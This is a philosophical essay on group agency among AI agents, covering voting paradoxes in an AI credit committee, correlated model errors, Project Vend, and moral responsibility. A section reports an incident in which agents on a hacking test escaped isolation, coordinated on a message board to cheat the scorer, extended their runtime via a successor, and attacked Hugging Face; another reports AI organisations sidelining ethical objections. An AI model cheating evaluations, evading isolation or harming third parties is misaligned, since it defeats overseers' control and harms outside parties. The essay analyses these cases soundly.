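| C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every member rejects the loan, each because of a different premise. But each premise has two supporters, so premise-based voting grants the loan.

The example helps clarify how a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members. Suppose that on another application all three members doubt the income and accept everything else. The members unanimously reject the loan in both cases, but the company rejects it only in the second. So the members' judgments on a proposition do not fix the company's judgment on that proposition. List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that supervenience must be "setwise", meaning that the members' whole sets of judgments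 across many propositions, together with the company's procedure, fix its judgment. But "the company thinks it should lend to the bakery" cannot be shorthand for what some or most of the members think, because none of them thinks it should.

It is less clear how far this supports the claim that group agents are irreducible. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's central argument is invalid. They note that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on what members think about others. They infer that one cannot readily reduce facts about the group to facts about its members, or predict the former from the latter. The credit committee supports the objection on prediction, since anyone who knows the rule and the nine votes on the premises can predict the loan decision with certainty. The company's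 attitude is still irreducible in a more modest sense, because one cannot translate it into the members' attitudes towards the same proposition or explain it without mentioning the procedure.

Another reply questions whether the members' judgments have to fix the group's. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) suggests that a systematic feedback relationship between the group's rationality and its members' dispositions to behave is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious. A company could create such feedback by adding its past decisions to what each AI agent reads, so that the agents' judgments on the next application depend partly on the company's earlier ones. This does not refute supervenience at any given moment, since the company's judgment today may still depend only on today's votes and the procedure. But explaining why the members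 voted as they did would require mentioning the company's past decisions.

Three human officers who had just discussed the bakery would probably notice that they all opposed the loan, and would reopen the discussion. If three AI agents submit only their votes on the premises, there is no record that they all oppose the loan, and the payments office would send the money. The company could also ask each agent for its view of the loan, and call in a person when all of them oppose it. It could not automatically refuse the loan in such cases, because it would then be rejecting the loan while accepting every premise for it.

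### What changes when the members are machines

The theorem applies to any two or more sources of judgments, whether or not they are human. List and Pettit assume that each source is perfectly rational, which they admit people seldom are. An AI agent that never contradicts itself therefore meets the theorem's assumptions better than an officer does. But three such agents can still produce the result in the bakery example, so better members alone do not solve the problem.

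The conditions are easier to give up when the members are AI systems, because their designer has more freedom than a company with human officers. Such a company cannot decide in advance what its officers will think, and it has to persuade them to accept unequal votes.

A designer can restrict the range of judgments. Suppose the company fills all three seats with copies of one model that scores income and collateral from 0 to 100. The copies differ only in how cautious they are, with the lenient copy accepting a premise at 50, the middle copy at 60 and the strict copy at 70. If the bakery scores 65 for income and 55 for collateral, the lenient copy accepts both premises, the middle copy accepts only the income, and the strict copy accepts neither. The copies' judgments are always unidimensionally aligned, so majority voting never leads to a contradiction. But the same copy is always in the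 middle, and the company always shares its view, so the other two could leave the committee without changing any decision. Among people, the member in the middle can change from one application to the next, which gives the others some influence.

Leaving ties aside, weighted majority voting among three members guarantees consistency only if one member has more than half of the votes, and that member then decides everything. If A has three votes and B and C have two each, any two members still outvote the third, so the bakery's result does not change. Weights can still be useful for giving more influence to members that make fewer mistakes.

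Fixing the order of issues seems the most promising option. Software can collect votes on the income and the collateral, then calculate the loan decision from them without ever putting the loan itself to a vote. Human officers can follow the same procedure, but they may be tempted to decide on the loan first and then vote on the income and collateral to fit. But the designer who fixes the order also chooses which majority the company will overrule, so the board should make that choice knowingly.

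AI agents often produce degrees of confidence, which List and Pettit distinguish from all-or-nothing judgments. Converting confidence into votes can make a single member inconsistent, a problem that human voting tends to hide. Suppose an agent is 70% confident that the income is genuine and 70% confident that the collateral is adequate, and the company counts anything above 60% as acceptance. The agent accepts both premises. If the two are independent, however, it can be only 49% confident that both are true, so it rejects the loan. Its judgments now contain the same contradiction as the bakery's, and they no longer meet the theorem's assumption that members are rational. The company can avoid this by deriving each member's vote on the loan from that member's votes on the premises, which applies premise-based reasoning within a single member.

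### What counts as a machine's judgment

The theory assumes that each member has one judgment on each question. A language model, the kind of AI system most such agents run on, may classify the collateral as adequate under one wording of the question and inadequate under another. Even with the same wording, its answers can differ between runs if the settings allow randomness.

An AI agent's vote is distinct from its judgment. The company needs a definite input, so it can write an official question, put it to the agent once and count the answer. Similarly, a human officer's signed ballot counts even if she would have voted differently at another time. But a vote that depends on irrelevant details of wording is poor evidence that the voter believes anything. Pettit's table-top robot is an agent because it keeps pursuing its goal as circumstances change. By the same standard, an AI agent judges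 that the collateral is adequate only if it gives the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. If its answer changes with the wording, whoever chose the wording has helped to decide the vote, and it seems better to say that the agent has voted without making a judgment.

The company might instead ask the question in several ways and take the most common answer. This makes the AI agent's judgment less arbitrary, but it combines the agent's answers like the votes of a small committee, so the discursive dilemma can arise within a single member. Suppose one wording leads the agent to accept both premises, a second leads it to accept only that the income is verified, and a third only that the collateral is adequate. The most common answers are then that the income is verified, that the collateral is adequate and that the company should not lend.

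Researchers also have to decide how to count members. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, treat each run of a model as one agent, so three runs of one model make a committee of three. They had 28 models vote on whether to approve or reject items, once with randomness turned off and three times with some randomness. Counting runs is sensible for measuring how much repeated runs add, but it would be an odd way to count a company's members, since the company could double its membership by running each model twice as many times. It makes more sense to count seats and to treat repeated runs as a way of finding out what the occupant of a seat judges.

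### The Condorcet jury theorem

Consistent judgments can still be false, and a lender cares at least as much about accuracy as about consistency. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument that groups are more reliable than individuals. It assumes that a question has a correct yes-or-no answer, that each member independently finds it with the same probability p, and that p is above one half. For three members, the probability of a correct majority is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are, or p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

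If three members vote independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (51.2% when all three are right plus 38.4% when exactly two are). With five members, the figure rises to 94.2%, and it approaches 100% as the committee grows. If each member is right less than half the time, majority voting makes the group less accurate than a single member. Three members who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

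The theorem also helps in choosing between premise-based and conclusion-based voting. Suppose that the company has its original two requirements, and that each of three members is right about each premise 80% of the time, with all the errors independent. The probability that the company makes the correct decision is then:

| The applicant in fact meets | Vote on the premises | Vote on the loan |
|---|---|---|
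| both requirements | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| one requirement | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| neither requirement | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Premise-based voting makes the company considerably better at recognising good applicants and slightly worse at rejecting bad ones. The 9.8-percentage-point gap in the top row equals the probability that a good applicant produces the bakery's pattern of votes.

All these figures assume that the members judge independently. If the members are identical copies that read the same file and always answer alike, a committee of any size is right 80% of the time, just as one member is. Such a committee also never faces the discursive dilemma, because its members never disagree. So the variety among members that can make a committee's majority views inconsistent also makes the committee more reliable than one member.

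Replacing officers with copies of one model can therefore make a committee worse even if the model is more accurate than the officers. Suppose each human officer is right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are all independent. A majority of three officers is right in 89.6% of cases. Replacing one officer with the model raises this to 91.2%. Replacing a second officer with another copy lowers it to 85%, because the two copies vote the same way and always form a majority. Replacing the last officer then makes no difference.

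Real members are usually somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose that each of a committee's five members is right 80% of the time, and that in 60% of cases they are all right or all wrong together, while in the rest they err independently. The majority is then right in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 94.2% = 85.7% of cases. Adding members can never raise this above 88%, because accuracy in the shared cases stays at 80%.

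Members can make the same errors without communicating. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* traces the problem to common causes, such as evidence that everyone sees. If the bakery's accounts are a skilful forgery, all the members who read them are likely to make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's theorem with one in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as a committee of exchangeable members grows, its probability of error approaches the proportion of situations in which a member is more likely to be wrong than right. In those situations, adding members makes the committee more likely to be wrong.

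### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. If that pattern continues, a company that buys the best model from each of three developers may get less variety than it expects.

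These figures do not apply directly to the jury theorem, because two members who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same answer. For a credit committee, the relevant figure is how often two members are wrong about the same application.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors are correlated among nine models from seven model families. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), converts this into about 2.2 "effective" votes for the nine models. Three members with the same correlation would have about 1.7 effective votes, and a panel of any size would have at most 2.6.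 The panel was right on 72% of items, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the annotators. That can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models amounted to only about 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and about two on a different task that asked which of two responses was better. The number of effective votes hardly changed when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and added some randomness. This suggests that a company cannot make its AI members independent by asking each of them the question differently. Individual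 models may still have changed their answers, since those changes could cancel out across the panel. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Li and Hai's experiment is closer to a credit committee, because their models had to approve or reject items such as factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems and computer programs. Li and Hai treat each vote as depending on a hidden score that is partly common to all members and partly the member's own. Between models from different families, the correlation of these scores averaged about 0.6. Between repeated runs of one model, the median was 1.00, so a majority of three runs was hardly better than one. In the simplest version of their statistical model, if members are each right 80% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the majority would still be wrong in about 14% of cases,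 even with an unlimited number of members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate of the same form, which rises to the error rate of a single model as the correlation approaches 1.

Several studies have found that a panel of models barely beats its best member, or does worse. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority vote did not always match it.

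Some evidence suggests, however, that copies of one model can improve a group's decision if they work from different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify who is speaking at city council meetings. All three run on the same underlying model, but each uses different inputs. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. The lending company could similarly give one AI agent the bakery's tax returns, another its bank statements and a third its sales records, and ask all three whether the income is genuine. A forged set of accounts would then be less likely to mislead them all.

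Shared errors also affect how many votes the company should require. A lender usually loses more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one, so it may want all three members to agree. If each member wrongly approves 20% of bad applications and they err independently, all three will approve only 0.8% of them. If the members are identical copies, all three will approve 20%, and requiring unanimity doesn't help. Li and Hai found that setting the number of required votes according to the costs of the two kinds of mistake reduced losses by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for the measured correlations brought the total reduction to about 16%. The costs therefore mattered more than the correlations in their data, though including the correlations changed the required number of votes in about 41% of cases.

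To replace the panel with the best single model, a company would have to know which model is best on its own loan applications. This is harder to determine than which model is best on a benchmark, where the correct answers are known, because the company learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The same lack of information makes it hard to measure how much its members' errors overlap. Keeping a human officer may be a partial safeguard. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the tasks where the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5, although this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Kohli notes that it is still an open question whether panels combining humans and models would do better.

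## Whether many AI agents make one agent, and whose goals it pursues

The lending company has a rule for combining its members' votes, but many groups of AI agents have none. Their developers give them tasks and a way to exchange messages, and the agents work out the rest. Such a group could be a single agent. Its members could instead be engaged in joint action, like the strangers who form a human chain to rescue a child. The group could also be a mere aggregate, in which agents behave alike or affect one another without a common plan.

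### Three tests

List and Pettit's conditions suggest three things to look for in a group of machines:

1. It keeps pursuing the same goals when its circumstances and its members change.
2. It corrects inconsistencies among its own judgments and plans.
3. Its goals and beliefs explain what it does better than an account of each member would.

No single test is enough to show that many AI agents make up one agent. Market prices often return to their old level after a shock, no matter who is trading, but a market has no goals. Sharing a goal is not enough either, because agents who act jointly share one only until the job is done.

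Pettit's *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* suggests looking for further evidence in how a system copes with its physical surroundings or deals with other agents. He argues that in practice only dealings with other agents can establish that a group is an agent, and that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. For instance, the bakery can hold the lending company to a loan offer. Pettit's five elements of group agency include the capacity for commitment and a voice that the members authorise to speak for the group.

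This requirement seems too strict for AI groups. Investigators can sometimes read AI agents' messages and even their written reasoning, which is far more than anyone can learn about a human committee. A group that worked in secret and never promised anyone anything could still pass all three tests. But a group can hardly make promises without some way of settling what it stands by as a whole, so a capacity for commitment is still good evidence that the group is one agent.

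### Measuring coordination in a guessing game

Researchers often attribute the success of AI teams to the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that such claims need a statistical test. One of its examples is an experiment from Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which investigated when a group of language-model agents is an integrated collective rather than just a collection of individuals.

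In his experiment, ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. Identical strategies tend to fail, because if all ten agents respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot. It helps if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs.

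Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third condition, the agents received personas and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

He then looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' behaviour provides jointly but not separately. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to guess high or low. One agent's guess tells us nothing about whether the two guesses match, but both guesses together settle it. One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error V (the gap between its total and the target) predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses X predict it:

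S = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all agents of I(X now; V next)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the current error provides 0.6 bits of information about the next error and each of the ten guesses provides 0.04 bits, S is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 bits. A positive S indicates synergy, but S can be negative even when synergy is present, because the sum counts the same information several times when agents behave alike.

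The typical value of S, corrected for bias, was above zero in all three conditions. But when Riedl tested the groups one by one, only about 3.5% had a significant result at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence therefore comes from pooling many groups and can't show that any particular group was integrated.

The conditions differed more clearly in how much information three agents' guesses together provided about the group's next error. This measure was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive when the agents were told to think about one another. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a collective. Even with it, three agents' guesses provided hardly more information than those of the most informative pair among them, and he attributes the groups' stability mainly to agents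 aligning with their shared feedback.

The more integrated groups did not succeed significantly more often than groups in the other conditions. Across the experiment, groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy (overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as alignment on the goal), but neither alone predicted success.

Riedl's measures are relevant to whether a group-level explanation works better than a member-by-member one. They provide little evidence about stable goals or self-correction, because the goal came from the agents' instructions, the game ended as soon as the group reached the target, and the group had no judgments to keep consistent. Riedl also cautions that synergy occurs in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. A more informative test would be to change the target halfway through the game, or replace half of the agents, and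 see whether the group recovers its division of roles.

### Project Vend

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic had three AI agents run a small shop for its employees. Claudius sold food and drinks, Clothius designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and Seymour Cash managed the business as chief executive. The group had the formal structure of a small corporate agent, with a profit goal, a division of labour and a rule that the chief executive had to approve all financial decisions.

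The shop did better than it had under Claudius alone, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic also brought in newer models and better tools, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents kept to a common goal. Their behaviour suggests that they pursued it inconsistently. Seymour Cash banned prices with a margin below 50%, yet approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the revenue entirely. On some nights Seymour Cash and Claudius drifted from business into long conversations about "eternal transcendence".

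When the agents made serious mistakes, people usually corrected them. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that US law bans onion futures. The authority to speak for the shop was not secure either. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius believed an employee who claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that a different employee, Mihir, was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in to give the job to Seymour Cash.

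Treating the shop as a rational business that seeks profit explains few of these mistakes. Facts about its individual agents explain them better. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from the models' training to be helpful, which made the agents act like a friend who wants to be nice. It also notes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which is another case of correlated errors.

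The three AI agents alone therefore look more like participants in a joint action than like one agent. They have a better claim to group agency as part of a group that includes the people who set the goals, wrote the procedures and overruled bad decisions. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Like a company's procedures, this made the result depend less on the individual's inclinations.

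The verdict would change if the AI agents ran the shop for months without people rescuing it and cancelled bad contracts themselves. The evidence would be especially strong if the shop kept to its rule on margins after Anthropic replaced Seymour Cash with a model from another developer, since the new manager would not share the old one's habits.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to leave messages that others could read. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat.

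The research organisations METR and Redwood Research sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

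The group's goal of deceiving the scorer lasted for days, even as agents came and went. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor that could run longer. While the successor was active, it sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. The group could also change its plans quickly. Once an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board joined the attack.

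Some agents took risks for the group by running experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts at the test but give the others useful information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for candidates with little of their budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. The risk-taking is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But individual motives could still explain it, because some of these agents already believed they had spoiled their own chances, and others were generally inclined to help their "peers".

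The board also had something like a false belief of its own. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that within four hours the agents found a universal way to cheat. They did not use it because they thought the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check. Anyone who knew the board's goal and its false belief could have predicted that hundreds of agents would spend days on an obstacle that did not exist.

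However, the members shared a goal and a belief. Many were copies of the same or similar models, and they formed the belief from reading a published paper about the test. The lending company's case is different because the company makes a loan that every member of its credit committee rejects.

The agents developed conventions for claiming a task, vetoing an action or telling others to stop. These conventions did not always work, and the agents sometimes came into conflict. Even when the conventions worked, they settled only who would do what, not what the group as a whole believed or should aim at. The board also had no authorised representative with whom Hugging Face could have negotiated.

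The incident is best described as joint action on an unusually large scale, with the beginnings of formal offices. The agents were more than an aggregate because they assigned work to one another, accepted it and made sacrifices for a common project. OpenAI had not asked them to pursue this goal. The goal grew out of what the agents thought their tests rewarded, and the board turned their many separate attempts to cheat into one project.

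How the incident ended leaves some doubt about how much the group depended on its leaders. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators do not know. By then, all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. The case for a single agent would be much stronger if the ordinary members had kept running and others had taken over the vacant roles and continued with the same plans. A record of the board adopting a policy that most participants opposed, and getting them to follow it, would also strengthen the case. Evidence that the agents would have made the same choices without any assignments would instead suggest that the group was an aggregate.

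All of this depends on evidence that is hard to check. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classifications of what the investigated agents were doing.

### Whether well-behaved members make a well-behaved group

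Even if each AI agent behaves well when a company tests it separately, the group may not. In the credit committee, for example, premise-based voting can lead the company to make a loan that every member rejects. Experiments have found other ways a group's behaviour can differ from that of its members.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models. Each model first judged the dilemmas alone, rating from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high for groups as for a model alone. Ratings did not change significantly in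 dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. All six models showed the shift, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

Human groups also become more willing to accept such harm. A study that Keshmirian and colleagues cite found that this happens because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the language models showed either less sensitivity to moral norms or more impartiality between strangers and familiar people.

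A utilitarian might welcome the shift, but it shows that a model's answers when asked alone do not predict what copies of it will accept after a discussion. The lending company would face a similar problem if it tested an AI agent alone and then let three copies discuss each application before voting. The shift is weaker evidence that the group is an agent in its own right, because the discussion changed the members' own ratings.

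Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested the convenient assumption more directly. They gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to organisations whose members all ran on the same model. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy of managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. In the other two, a team of AI agents developed software. The researchers based the consultancy tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted more customers and higher profits. This task was based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which pursued that aim through discriminatory lending and had to pay a large settlement.

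An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, measured by how closely they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than single agents on business value but lower on ethics, by an average of 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were left out. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from organisations also rated those lower on ethics, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

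The transcripts suggest two explanations. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents that only had to make a financial projection or search the web did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with a broader view did raise concerns, but colleagues ignored these agents and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers helped little, and in one software run an agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, even though it had developed a more balanced method.

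A credit committee could fail in the same way. One AI agent might check incomes correctly and another value collateral correctly, while neither checks whether the company is turning down most applicants from one part of the city. The company would then pursue profit without a constraint that either agent would have respected if it had handled the whole application.

The size of the effect depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it almost disappeared in a software task about treating patients with sepsis. In a task about recommending news, it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations.

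One counterexample is enough to show that well-behaved members do not always make a well-behaved group. The results do not establish how often groups of well-behaved members misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers built every task around a conflict between profit and ethics, and many business decisions involve no such conflict.

### The production web

The same worry applies to an economy of many companies. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme version, the "production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, competing companies adopt software that recommends management decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that automate soon overtake those that do not. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can supply everything they need. Each company aims at something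 like maximum production in its own sector. People find it increasingly hard to tell whether this activity benefits them. By the time they are certain that it does not, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland.

The production web would not be a single agent. Each company in it may be one, but no procedure combines their judgments and nobody can make commitments for all of them. The web would keep moving in the same direction even if some companies failed, because competition would push their replacements to behave the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose outcome depends little on which agents carry it out. The web could therefore have a stable effect on the world without having a goal.

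One objection is that the companies' human owners do not want to run out of water, so AI managers that really served the owners would warn them and help them agree on limits. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, argued along these lines in response to Critch. On this view, the machines in the scenario are not well-behaved, so the scenario does not show that well-behaved members can make a harmful whole.

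This objection seems right about what the owners would want collectively, but each of them can do little alone. If the lending company stops using AI agents, its borrowers may go to a faster rival, and the economy will hardly change. A faithful AI manager could tell the board this and still have no better option to offer. Critch's scenario therefore depends on owners and governments failing for a long time to agree on common rules. They often do fail, but they have also made rules on pollution and product safety that apply to every competitor.

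### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument to states and cultures. The paper argues that large institutions serve people because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the institutions need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after the people who used to do it.

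The losses may reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that collects most of its taxes from such companies would have less reason to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence in this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. They compare the risk to some states funded by oil revenue, where rulers depend less on taxing their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

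The argument may give too much weight to the need for human work. Pensioners do little paid work, but in many countries they keep considerable influence through their votes and savings. Laws could protect everyone else in the same way. A defender can reply that pensioners live among workers, officials and soldiers who have their own reasons to uphold the laws that protect them, and that every state so far has needed such people. The comparison shows that some people can keep influence without working, but not that a whole population could.

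Another objection is that a gradual process leaves time to respond. AI advisers that serve their users well might help people respond by showing them how their influence is changing and helping them negotiate. Whether this would be enough depends on competition. The lending company's board may keep the legal power to overrule an all-AI credit committee, but if borrowers expect an answer within minutes, every human review could lose the company customers, making that power impractical to use. A regulator could change this by requiring all lenders to allow time for human review, so that the company's rivals would face the same delay.

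## Whether a corporate agent made of machines can be morally responsible

Suppose the lending company's all-AI credit committee spends a year refusing almost every applicant from one part of the city, and several sound businesses close. No person voted on any of the refusals, but List warns against inferring that the committee is to blame just because somebody has to be. A hurricane can cause enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but that does not make the hurricane responsible. Anyone who blames the committee must first show that it is fit to be held responsible, meaning that it has the capacities that make an agent a proper target of blame.

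### Three conditions of fitness

List builds on his work with Pettit and proposes three conditions:

1. **Moral agency.** The entity can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and it responds appropriately to those judgments.
2. **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to assess its choices morally, or reasonable access to that information.
3. **Control.** It has the control it needs to choose between its options.

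He allows that the conditions may need fine-tuning, but assumes that they are necessary and sufficient. Failing to meet any of them is a familiar reason for not blaming someone. A dog that bites a visitor has goals and acts on them, but cannot judge that biting is wrong. A person whose captors have kept all relevant information from her fails the second condition through no fault of her own. Someone with a psychological compulsion may know that an action is wrong but lack the control to avoid it.

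List and Pettit's book divides the conditions slightly differently. According to *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte, 2017), the first is that the agent faces a choice between doing something good and doing something bad, and the second combines moral judgment with access to the evidence. On either version, a company can qualify only if it is organised in the right way. List's examples include compliance departments and ethics committees, which allow a company to judge for itself what is permissible and act on that judgment.

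### Conversability

Pettit calls such companies conversable, meaning that they are open to challenge by reasons and able to answer with them. A baker whose loan application has failed can write to the lending company and argue that it treated her district unfairly. The company can then withdraw the refusal or defend it. Training can change what a dog does, and a dam can change where a river flows, but neither the dog nor the river will respond to an argument.

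A referee suggested to List that a company may be conversable only because its human members are. List replies that this would not matter, because different kinds of mechanism can produce conversability, just as they can produce agency. A machine would need a different mechanism from a company's. This reply assumes that an agent can respond to moral reasons without a human grasp of morality, which some philosophers deny.

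Conversability is hard to establish for language models because they produce fluent justifications for almost anything. One check is whether the agent changes its mind for good reasons and not for bad ones. Claudius, the AI shopkeeper in Project Vend, readily changed its mind when an employee made a claim without any evidence, which suggests that it was pliable rather than conversable. A second check is whether the reasons the agent gives are the ones that led to its decision. If the committee tells the baker that her income was too low, the company can resubmit her application with only the income raised. If the committee still refuses, but approves that application when the address is changed to another district, her income was not the real reason for the refusal.

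Human loan officers would sometimes fail these checks too, because people give in to pressure and misreport their motives. We still hold them responsible, so the checks cannot require perfection. But even an agent that wrote well would not be conversable if its stated reasons had no reliable connection with its decisions.

### The functional case for machines

List's argument for machine responsibility starts from companies. If a company can meet the three conditions through its rules and procedures, an entity does not need a human body or brain to meet them. He therefore sees no reason in principle why an entity made of electronic hardware could not meet them too. Since he also regards group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence, he suggests that corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility. He does not claim that existing AI systems meet the conditions. Whether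 a particular system does is an empirical question, as it is for a particular company.

Laukyte argues that machines could in principle meet every one of List and Pettit's conditions that groups can. For example, a military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot at civilians faces a morally significant choice, whether or not it takes moral considerations into account. She finds moral judgment the hardest condition for a machine to meet, because a robot has no members whose judgment it can draw on, as a group does. She answers that robots could learn from people's behaviour and that nothing about their programming rules out moral reasoning, although in 2017 she did not think they engaged in it.

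Language models have since made the first part of this condition seem easier to meet. The six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested all rated how acceptable it would be to harm one person for the sake of others. But a model can produce a rating or cast a vote without making a judgment.

Laukyte borrows an analogy from List and Pettit, in which members do not deprive a group of control over its actions, just as neurons do not deprive a person of control over hers. Laukyte adds that designers do not deprive a machine of control either. This last step is weaker because neurons and members are parts of the person or group, while designers are not parts of the machine. The proper counterpart would be the machine's own circuits and software. Designers are more like parents, a comparison List also makes. Parents help to make people who they are, but they are not the agents of what their adult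 children do. The main question in the argument from design is whether designers are enough like parents.

List describes two ways of giving a machine the capacity for moral judgment. Engineers can program it with moral constraints, or train it on many examples of decisions that people have labelled right or wrong. Constraints make it easier to verify in advance that the machine will comply, but nobody has managed to write down morality in full. Training may reproduce human judgment better, though it is harder to check. The lending company could combine the two by setting a fixed rule against using an applicant's district and training the machine to recognize which other facts are stand-ins for it.

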